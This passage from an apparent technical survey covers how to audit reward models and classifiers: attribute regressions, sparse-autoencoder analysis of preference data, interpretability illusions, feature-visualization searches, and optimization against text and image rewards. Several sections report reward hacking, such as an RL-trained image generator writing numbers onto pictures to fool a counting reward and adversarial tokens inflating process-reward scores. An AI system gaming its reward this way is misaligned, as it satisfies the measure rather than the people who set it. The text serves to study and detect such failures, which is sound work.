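r(x_i, y) = α_i + β₁f₁(y) + β₂f₂(y) + … + error

where each f is 1 if the response has a certain attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the number of points that go with the attribute. The term α_i absorbs whatever the two responses to a prompt share, including c(x_i). Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for the other removes it entirely, so the estimates come only from attributes that one response has and the other lacks.

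Revel and colleagues used 160,800 pairs of dialogues from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each dialogue for 19 attributes. They then compared a small open reward model before and after it was trained on these pairs. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. For comparison, the later model's rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Comparing the two versions showed what changed with training on this dataset, which the later model's exemplars alone could not show.

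The later version still gave the rejected dialogue a higher reward in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the annotators on only 34% of the pairs that both versions got wrong, compared with 86% of those that both got right. Many of these apparent errors may therefore come from noisy human choices. The labels are imperfect too, and Revel and colleagues found that some depended on which language model assigned them. Their regression also can't find an attribute that isn't on the list.

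### Patterns in the data and patterns in the reward

ARGO and feature imprint both start from the reward model's scores. Movva and colleagues instead studied the human choices used to train reward models, without listing attributes in advance. They turned each response's meaning into a vector and, for each pair of responses, subtracted one vector from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each difference with a few features from a fixed set, here about 4 out of 32. A language model described the features, and a regression then estimated how each one changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

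| Dataset | Attribute | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a chatbot comparison site) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

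Preferences often differed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes several datasets can't predict from such a table which preference the reward model will learn.

In one case, Movva and colleagues confirmed that a reward model had learned a pattern in its training data. A model trained on LMArena chose the right response on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models on which random choice would score 25%. The researchers reversed the human choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its scores on other subjects did not change significantly.

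Without a test of this kind, a pattern in the choices is only a guess about the reward. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a system that finds shortcuts in text data, illustrates the problem. It has a language model propose surface patterns as short programs that return true or false for any text. It runs these programs on the data and keeps the patterns that are significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of it. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the system to each part of RewardBench 2, treating "chosen" and "rejected" as the labels.

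| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern in the response | More common among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Chosen | 3.6 |

Ravuru and Srivastava describe several of these results as known biases of reward models. But they ran the analysis without a reward model, so the odds ratios only show how the chosen and rejected responses in the benchmark differ. The first row would be the same whether a reward model penalised responses of more than 300 words, favoured them or ignored them. The last row, on Harry Potter, isn't evidence of a reward model's preference either, and Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to noise from particular topics.

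Ravuru and Srivastava's work on text classifiers shows that a model does not always rely on a strong pattern in its training data. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK found ten patterns in the data. They then had a language model rewrite examples to remove each pattern without changing the right answer, and checked whether the classifier became less confident in the label associated with that pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

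One pattern paired a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second, and had an odds ratio of 5.39 for contradiction. Removing it made BERT about 7 percentage points less confident of a contradiction but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed the test on both models. That result is weaker evidence, because the test had only 27 rewritten examples and the average drop of 7.4 points was similar to the drops for patterns that passed.

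In film reviews, words such as "superb" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the labels, but removing them while preserving the reviewer's opinion changed BERT's confidence by less than one point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested across two datasets had a significant effect.

An auditor with access to the reward model can avoid part of this problem by ranking responses by reward rather than by people's choices. Even then, an attribute of the top responses may not be what raised their scores.

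### Attributes that travel together or never appear

Suppose a reward model gives accurate responses 2 points and inaccurate ones 0, whether or not they have headings. In a corpus of 500 accurate and 500 inaccurate responses, 450 of the accurate ones and 50 of the inaccurate ones have headings. Headings therefore appear in 90% of the top-scoring half. Responses with headings average 1.8 points and those without average 0.2, so headings appear to add 1.6 points even though they have no effect on the score. The auditor can correct this by comparing only responses of equal accuracy, but accuracy is much harder to label than headings.

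A regression that includes two attributes can separate their effects only if they sometimes occur apart. Revel and colleagues dropped any attribute if the others explained more than 80% of its variation. This makes the remaining estimates more stable, but if the reward did depend on the dropped attribute, its effect will be included in the estimates for the attributes that usually occur with it.

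The 34-point fall for sustainability in the Community Alignment data shows how misleading this can be. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, so annotators were probably rejecting answers that strayed from the question. The fall alone would suggest that they dislike environmental advice, even though 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still penalise sustainability where it is relevant, and exemplars from the same data would not show whether it does.

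Exemplars can show a preference for an attribute only if the corpus contains it. In comparison data, the attribute must also differ between responses to the same prompt. Movva and colleagues call the attributes that do differ a dataset's measurable preferences, and auditors can list them before scoring anything. They compared two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses from 21 language models, and the responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether they refused. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed mostly in content. An auditor who used only PRISM could learn about refusals but miss most preferences about the substance of advice.

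Rare attributes are nearly as hard to find. If one response in 10,000 has an attribute, a corpus of 20,000 responses contains about two examples, and a language model asked to propose explanations will often miss the attribute.

### When another corpus gives another answer

Even a pattern that is clear to several readers may hold only in the corpus where they found it. BERT turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) treated each number as the activation of a neuron. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 showed a different pattern in each of three corpora.

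| Corpus | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | Historical events, each beginning with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

A reader who saw only the Quora questions would reasonably have concluded that the neuron detects song titles. To find out how common such patterns were, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth corpus, a random sample of Wikipedia, and had two annotators read sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted sum of the 768 numbers), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

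| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 20 of 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Top for a random direction | 27 of 33 | 0 | 6 |
| Drawn at random | 4 of 29 | 14 | 11 |

The annotators agreed on a pattern far more often in the top-scoring sets, so they weren't simply imagining patterns everywhere. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

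The result for random directions is the most worrying one for someone auditing a reward model, because a reward is also a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's final vector, plus a constant. People found patterns just as readily for random weights, so a clear pattern among the top responses is weak evidence about the weights. However, training adjusts a reward model's weights and vectors so that this sum predicts people's choices, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT without further training, so their experiment doesn't show how often the same illusion occurs with rewards.

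They traced the illusion to three causes. First, each corpus occupied its own region of vector space, distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus, so the sentences furthest in a given direction came from a different region for each corpus. Second, sentences with similar meanings had similar vectors, so the few at the edge of a region tended to resemble one another whether or not the direction meant anything. Third, annotators varied in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

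The most unusual 1% of Quora questions, those furthest from the rest, filled 48% of the top places across all neurons. Removing them didn't eliminate the illusion, but an auditor should still check whether a few strange items dominate the list.

Some patterns did appear in all four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into fifths, and counted 915 common words and other tokens in each fifth. Within a single corpus, a token's count rose or fell steadily across the fifths for between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce.

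Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. For a reward model, an auditor can rank the responses in each corpus by how far their reward differs from the prompt's average, from lowest to highest, and count how often the attribute appears in each fifth of the ranking. If bold headings become steadily more common towards the top in forum answers, chatbot outputs and technical support messages, the pattern is unlikely to come from one corpus. If the trend appears in only one corpus, the description may be wrong, or the reward may depend on the kind of prompt, as with the preference for lists that appeared only with how-to guides.

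## Generating images that maximise a score

A synthetic optimum depends on the search that produced it, so an auditor has to know how these searches work and how a poor one can mislead.

The basic method, which Simonyan and colleagues used, is gradient ascent. For an image x with score s(x), the gradient ∇s(x) has one entry for every value in the image (three per pixel, for red, green and blue), and each entry gives the rate at which the score would rise if that value increased. The search repeats a single update:

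x_{t+1} = x_t + η · ∇s(x_t)

Here x_t is the image after t steps, and the step size η is a small positive number. In practice, the auditor's program does the following.

1. Start with a grey image or random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and record the score.
3. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient, as in training, but leave the weights alone.
4. Add η times the gradient to the image, and clip any value that a pixel can't take.
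5. Go back to step 2, for a few hundred or a few thousand rounds.

Suppose an image has only two values, x₁ and x₂, both 0.5, and its score is 3x₁ − x₂. The score is then 1.0 and the gradient is (3, −1). One step with η = 0.1 changes the values to 0.8 and 0.4, which raises the score to 2.0. In a real network the gradient changes as the image does, so the program has to recalculate it at every step.

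### Why the plain method draws noise

*Inceptionism*, a 2015 Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, describes starting from random noise and adjusting it to raise a classifier's score for "banana". By itself this didn't work very well. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, reports that the plain method produces an image full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. Such an image can get a very high score even though nobody would recognise anything in it.

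Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A 227-by-227 colour image has 154,587 values. Suppose moving any one of them by a single brightness level changes the score by only 0.001. If these effects add up, moving every value one level in the direction that raises the score adds about 155 points without visibly changing the picture. Drawing a banana requires thousands of pixels to change together, and the gradient at a noise image does little to steer the search toward that.

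The network's design also contributes. Many classifiers slide small filters across the image in steps of more than one pixel. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two at a time, every second pixel along a row falls under two filter positions and the others fall under one. In two dimensions, a pixel can fall under one, two or four positions. The gradient at each pixel sums the contributions from all the positions that cover it, so the gradient tends to have a checkerboard pattern, which each update adds to the image. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation but say they don't fully understand the noise.

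The network does give the noise a high score, which matters if attackers can submit any file. But the noise makes it harder to understand why the classifier scores ordinary photographs as it does.

### What each remedy assumes about photographs

All the remedies restrict the search to images that resemble photographs in some way. Olah and colleagues arrange them on a spectrum, with unrestricted search at one end and dataset exemplars at the other. Stronger restrictions produce more realistic images, but they also bring back the misleading correlations that make exemplars hard to interpret.

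**Smoothness penalties** rest on the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar values. The search maximises s(x) − λR(x), where R might be total variation, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. The assumption holds for sky and skin but fails at edges, so these penalties weaken outlines along with noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel only with neighbours of similar colour, keeps more of the edges. If a classifier relies on fine texture, a smoothness penalty will hide that from the auditor.

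**Random shifts and rotations** are based on the assumption that a small camera movement doesn't change what a picture shows. Before each step, the program slightly moves, turns or resizes the image at random, which favours images that score well on average across these versions. A one-pixel checkerboard loses its effect because moving it by one pixel turns it into its negative, while a dog is still recognisable after a small shift. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

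**A Fourier parameterisation** relies on the fact that photographs contain much more energy in broad, gradual variations than in fine ones. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The search adjusts numbers z that describe the waves, and the program computes the image as

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together, and w is larger for broad waves than for fine ones. Suppose w is 10 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, and the score is equally sensitive to both. The weight enters twice, once in the gradient with respect to z and once when z becomes an image, so under the plain update the broad wave grows 10,000 times as fast. The highest peaks are still where they were, and a long enough search could reach the noise. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method only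 speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks.

**Learned image generators** limit the search to images that a particular network can produce. Someone trains a generator G on photographs so that it turns a short vector z into a realistic picture. The auditor then searches for the z that maximises s(G(z)). This method's results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts are due to the audited model and which to the generator. A generator trained on the footballer photographs in the earlier example would tend to draw a ball beside every striped shirt, whether the classifier had learned to reward the ball or the shirt.

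**MACO** fixes how much of each frequency the image contains. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used the Fourier method on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and found much more high-frequency energy in the results than in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. So they set the magnitude of every wave to its average in ImageNet, r, and let the search change only the phases φ:

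x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))

This assumes that objects differ mainly in phase, and Fel and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more sensitive to changes in phase than in magnitude. The only random changes MACO needs at each step are a little added noise and a crop to about a quarter of the image. To check the finished images, Fel and colleagues showed them to six other classifiers. When the audited network was ResNetV2, the classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of MACO's images and in 20% to 64% of the Fourier method's. For the vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% and 25% to 62%.

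They also switched off the random changes to test their effect. The table shows results for a third network, FlexiViT, without the mask that MACO normally lays over parts of the finished image.

| Search | Distance from real images of the class | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 618 | 5.1 |
| MACO without cropping | 680 | 8.2 |
| MACO without cropping or noise | 707 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with random changes | 673 | 3.2 |
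| Fourier without random changes | 736 | 12.4 |

For both methods, the least realistic images had the highest logits. When each method used its random changes, MACO's images were more realistic than the Fourier method's and had higher logits, so greater realism doesn't always mean a lower score. But a MACO image isn't the classifier's highest-scoring input, since it scores less than half as much as the search could reach. Fel and colleagues also warn that showing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum. If a classifier relied on a faint watermark of fine lines, for instance, MACO could show little of it because it allows little high-frequency energy in the image.

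**VITAL** (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising a score. It records the activations that a set of reference images causes in several layers of the network, then changes a new image until its activations have the same distribution. For a class score, the references are random photographs of the class. To compare two sets of activations, the program sorts both and takes the mean squared difference. If one feature has activations of 0, 4 and 1 at three places in the new image, and 3, 0 and 2 in the reference, the sorted lists are 0, 1, 4 and 0, 2, 3, and the difference is 0.67. This comparison ignores where a feature appears but still depends on how often it appears strongly. It therefore discourages the repeated eyes and snouts that fill many synthetic optima, because photographs of a dog rarely contain so many.

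Görgün and colleagues checked whether ResNet50 assigned the intended class to images made for it, and whether CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to captions, did too.

| Images | ResNet50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | | 69.1% |

MACO did far worse here than in Fel and colleagues' tests, which used different networks and larger images, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the set-up. VITAL's results are not very surprising, since an image whose activations match those of real spaniels ought to count as a spaniel. More important for an auditor, VITAL's images summarise what the network detects in typical photographs and are not synthetic optima. If every photograph of a footballer includes a ball, VITAL's image will probably include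 one too.

### Logit or probability

The low figures for the Fourier method and MACO may seem odd, because both methods maximise the score of the intended class. But nothing in a logit search keeps the other classes' scores down, and Görgün and colleagues found that irrelevant features in these images misled the network into predicting something else. A search on probability would take the other classes into account. Its gradient is

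∇P_c = P_c · (∇S_c − sum of P_k ∇S_k over all classes k)

The sum shows how the search can raise the probability by lowering other classes' scores, as in the earlier dog and cat example. A second problem is that the factor P_c can make the gradient about a thousand times smaller at the start, when a network with 1,000 classes may give each a probability of about 0.001. The gradient shrinks towards zero again as P_c approaches 1, because the two terms in the bracket then cancel.

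Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising logits than by maximising probabilities, and mention both explanations without settling which is right. They add that probability works well when the search also uses a strong learned model of what images look like. An auditor testing a filter that blocks anything above a certain probability should also search on probability, since the filter uses it. This choice doesn't arise with a reward model, because it has no rival classes.

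### What the searches revealed

The best-known examples come from *Feature Visualization*, which compares dataset photographs with synthesised images for single units in GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The photographs that most strongly activated one unit showed baseballs, but the synthesised image showed stripes. For a second unit, the photographs showed animal faces and the synthesised image showed snouts. For a third, the photographs showed clouds and the synthesised image showed a fluffy texture.

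In each pair, the photographs suggest an object and the synthesised image suggests some part or property of it. A snout and a face always appear together in photographs, like the footballer's stripes and ball, but a search can produce one without the other. Olah and colleagues present the pairs as questions ("baseball or stripes?"), and the images alone don't answer them. Answering this one would require measuring how strongly the unit responds to a striped shirt. The examples also concern inner units, and a class score depends on many of those.

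Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images by maximising a classifier's score for "dumbbell", and every picture had a muscular arm attached to the weight. They suggested that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Nobody would notice the arm as evidence in a photograph of a weightlifter, where an arm is expected, but these pictures began as noise, so the arm is there because it raised the score. This inference depends on the search having had no other constraint except a general one that nearby pixels should be similar, which contains no information about arms. If a learned generator had drawn the same picture, the arm could have come from the generator.

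### What a single optimum leaves out

A synthesised image normally shows one way of getting a high score. One GoogLeNet unit seemed from its optimum to detect the tops of dogs' heads, since the picture contained eyes and edges that curved downwards. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once and added a term that penalised them for being alike:

sum of s(x_a) over all images a − μ · (sum of similarity(x_a, x_b) over all pairs)

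where μ sets how much variety counts. The similarity measure compares which of the network's filters tend to respond together in each image, which captures texture more than layout. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had something like fur. Among the photographs that activated the unit was a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur, which supports the broader description.

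In other cases, the varied images showed that no single description fit the unit. One unit responded to several kinds of ball, and another to cats, foxes and cars. This problem is likely to be worse for a class score, because a good dog classifier has to recognise both a close-up of a face and a whole animal seen from the side. If the close-up can reach a slightly higher logit, a single search may never produce the side view.

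The variety term can push images apart by adding things unrelated to the score, such as stray eyes, and it doesn't divide the results as a person would, for example into footballs and tennis balls. Another way to get variety is to start the search from different real photographs, though Olah and colleagues say an early version of this had limited success.

Weak preferences are easy to miss too. If a collar adds 0.5 points to the dog score but drawing one adds 0.8 points to the smoothness penalty, the search will leave it out, even though collars raise the score of every photograph that has one. An optimum also doesn't show features that lower the score, unless the auditor runs the search to minimise the score as well. A ranked corpus is better for finding both, because it contains inputs at every level of the score.

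### Image reward models and generators that search

Image reward models are in one way easier to audit, because developers already search for high-scoring images when they train an image generator on the reward, and an auditor can examine what the trained generator produces. The generator is also a learned model of images, so its outputs usually look like pictures instead of noise.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. They treated each of 50 steps as a decision and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring sequences of decisions more likely. Two of their rewards depended only on file size, and these are a useful test of the method because what they favour is already known. Rewarded for small files, the generator removed backgrounds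 and smoothed what remained. Rewarded for large files, it eventually produced high-frequency noise, which was the correct result in this case because noise is hard to compress.

Another reward was meant to measure how well a picture matched its prompt. A vision-language model called LLaVA described the picture, and a text comparison method measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. This reward isn't a reward model in the sense used here, because nobody trained it on preferences. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The writing evidently affected the number LLaVA reported. Exemplars from a collection of wildlife photographs would be unlikely to expose this, since few such photographs have the number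 of animals written on them.

Black and colleagues give this as an example and don't say how often it happened. For their main results, they hand-picked the last version of each generator before its pictures began to deteriorate, so an auditor looking only at those results would have missed it. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like when they rewarded the generator for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". They suggest that the reward may favour cartoons because LLaVA finds them easier to describe, or that the generator, independently of the reward, may have learned from its original training data that dolphins on bicycles are usually drawings.

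More recent systems have similar problems. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage unrequested, garbled text, and adds a separate check to penalise it. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a picture from a generator trained for 500 steps on HPSv3, an image reward model. Given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added a person, and the picture still scored highly.

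Training one generator on several rewards helps separate the reward's influence from the generator's. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) did this with the generator Janus-Pro in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. With HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3, its pictures became vivid and oversaturated. With an object detector as the reward, they became simple scenes centred on the requested objects. These differences must come from the rewards, since the starting generator was the same. Misshapen objects, such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets, appeared with every reward they tried.

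To test whether all these rewards favour misshapen objects, Hong and colleagues collected and scored 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one flawed for the same prompt.

| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |

HPS scored the unflawed picture higher only slightly more often than chance, and the detector usually gave both pictures the same score, so the flaws seem to have little effect on either reward. If training pushes a generator hard towards something else, these rewards won't stop the quality of its drawing from deteriorating. An auditor who finds a striking feature in a synthetic optimum therefore has to consider that the feature may not affect the reward. Aesthetic Score differs from these two because it more often gave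 the flawed picture the higher score.

### Searching through a generator's noise

An auditor can also leave the generator's weights fixed and search over its starting noise. In a method called ReNO, a fast generator G turns a noise vector ε and a prompt p into a picture in one step, and the search repeats

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + η · ∇[K(ε_t) + λ · R(G(ε_t, p), p)]

where R is the reward, λ its weight, and K a term that keeps the noise close to what the generator expects. This is gradient ascent through a learned generator, as described above, except that the score also depends on a prompt.

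*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ReNO to audit several image rewards with three generators. In one experiment, the prompts asked for a full-body photo of a person of a stated gender, often with a stated race and an everyday activity such as eating a pizza. None asked for sexual or suggestive content. A separate classifier judged whether each picture was sexually explicit or suggestive before and after the search. With PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between pictures, the share judged explicit or suggestive rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

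A second experiment used prompts that specified only an occupation, such as "photo of a doctor". Abdel Magid and colleagues first found noise vectors from which the generator would draw, say, a Black female doctor, and then maximised each reward starting from those vectors. They classified race and gender by comparing each picture with portraits of people who had reported their own. Of the pictures that didn't begin as White, 89.2% ended as White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Pictures that began as White nearly always stayed White.

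These starting points took a long search to find, so they may be fragile, and any disturbance might return the picture to the generator's usual doctor. As a partial check, Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised the rewards instead. The pictures mostly remained non-White, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the shift.

They also scored sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in race and gender, with no search involved. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", which agrees with the direction of the search. However, both rewards ranked Asian people lowest, while minimising the rewards changed more pictures' classification to Black. The generator's own tendencies probably affect where the search goes. The race labels also came from CLIP's internal representation of each picture, and HPS is a modified version of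 CLIP, so some of the measured shift could come from a shared quirk. The audit's supposedly neutral comparison is hard to interpret, because the main text describes a score that rewards fine detail, but the formula in the appendix rewards its absence.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, compared such a search with evidence from real faces. They took 100 photographs and used an editing network to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, which gave 16,000 pictures. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of the five preference-trained models, with correlations from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. For the fifth, ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30. CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, showed no such pattern.

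They then ran ReNO for 20 steps with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate network rated the attractiveness of each face from 0 to 1. ReNO raised the reward by making the faces more attractive, the opposite of what the prompt asked for. The average rating over 5,000 pictures rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo.

The preference was much less obvious in unedited photographs. Mannering and colleagues tested these with HPSv3 because it was the only one of the five whose training had included real photographs. The correlation between attractiveness and reward was 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. An auditor looking at the top-scoring photographs could easily have thought this influence was minor, or missed it.

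## Generating text that maximises a reward

Gradient ascent works on images because a pixel's brightness can change slightly, but text is made of discrete tokens that can't be adjusted in small steps. A reward model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The gradient shows how the reward would change if one of these vectors moved slightly, but the new vector would almost never match another token's embedding.

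An auditor could let the vectors move freely and replace each one at the end with the nearest real embedding. To see how this can fail, suppose an embedding is a single number and the vocabulary has three tokens, at 0, 1 and 4, with rewards of 2, −1 and 3. Between the tokens at 1 and 4, the reward rises to a peak of 10 at 2.2. Gradient ascent stops at the peak, where there is no token. The nearest token is at 1, and it has the lowest reward of the three. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites earlier work in which such rounding produced low-scoring text.

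Another approach gives each position a mixture of tokens, whose proportions can change gradually, and pushes each mixture towards a single token as the search proceeds. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) applied it to process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution and don't learn from preferences. With 100 optimised tokens, the average score on a set of competition problems rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which would add nothing to a wrong proof. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.437. *Reward Under Attack* suggests that this model resists because a solution gets the score of its worst step, and raising one step's score lowered the scores of others. The search may also have missed high-scoring strings.

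The more common methods for text try whole tokens and check the actual reward of each attempt.

### Scoring every one-token response

If the response is a single token, an auditor can score the whole vocabulary instead of searching. Christian and colleagues did this with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, each built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 language models. Nine were from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The researchers used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token as a response, including word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and spaces, and sorted the tokens by reward. The top token is the true optimum for that prompt and length, which no search over longer text can guarantee.

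The table compares two of these models, both from the same developer. It leaves out variants of the same word.

| | Built on Gemma 2 (2B) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | LOVE (4.56), felicity (4.47), sonder (4.22), Wonder (4.19), HOPE (4.16) | freedom (3.36), LOVE (3.25), LIFE (3.20), CONNECTION (2.97), imagination (2.84) |
| Among the lowest | Words for rape and murder, slurs, Hitler (−9.56) | .assertFalse (−11.43), homosexuals (−11.31), jihadists (−11.06) |

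("Sonder" is a word John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.) The lowest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based model mostly concern harm, while those of the Llama-based model are mostly fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had more influence on the Gemma-based model and training for helpfulness had more on the Llama-based one.

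A corpus of real responses would contain many answers of "love" from people and chatbots, but hardly any of ".assertFalse" or "homosexuals", so the rewards for those two would remain unknown. The chatbots' own probabilities are not much help either. When the researchers listed the tokens that Gemma language models were most likely to write in reply, many of the top ones were common openings such as "The" and "A".

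The low rewards for words that name groups of people are the most worrying result. "Homosexuals" received the second-lowest reward in the Llama-based model's vocabulary, and the Gemma-based model gave "blacks" (−9.25) almost the same reward as "killers" (−9.31). Christian and colleagues think that such words appear unusually often in the rejected or unsafe responses of preference data, and that the models learned to penalise the words themselves. But the name of any group is an odd answer to this question, so an auditor who finds a low reward for one group should check the rewards for other groups before concluding that the model penalises that group in particular.

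Human ratings help to distinguish answers that a reward model devalues from answers that are merely odd. The website EloEverything shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices, covering more than 7,000 items, and had the ten reward models score the same items as answers to a similar question. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The τ between people and models averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Without ties, a τ of 0.29 means that two rankings order about 65% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The reward models agreed more with one another, with an average τ of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

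Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while its average rank across the models was about 6,600th. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for visitors and about 5,900th for the models. The visitors were volunteers who may not be representative, they saw pictures, and nobody told them to judge greatness. Those differences could account for much of the low overall agreement, but they seem less likely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places for one group's name.

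The average also hides differences between the models. "Unconditional love" scored highest in five of them, but "Sports bra" scored highest in one and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics, in another. An auditor can't assume that findings about one highly ranked reward model apply to another.

Christian and colleagues also found that common words tended to get higher rewards. Positive words are common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis holding emotional tone constant. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant preference for common words.

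| Prompt asks for | Without adjusting for tone | After adjusting for tone |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Tone explains much of the apparent preference when the prompt asks for something good, but none of it when the prompt asks for something bad. The researchers suspect that this preference comes from the underlying language model, which has learned how often words occur. It would be hard to notice in a corpus, where common words fill both the top and the bottom of any ranking. Exhaustive search, by contrast, scores each token once, however rare.

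Asking for the worst thing also tested whether the reward depended only on how well a word answered the question. If it did, words that scored well on one prompt should have scored badly on the other. Some words, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, and many scored badly on both. A word that ranks near the top for two opposite questions must get part of its reward from something other than its meaning as an answer.

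A one-word response has no headings, almost no length and no argument that could be wrong, so it can't show how a reward model weighs accuracy against style. The method is also limited to questions that a single word can answer. Most preference data consists of much longer responses, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far their findings apply to a chatbot in training.

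### A preference that came with the language model

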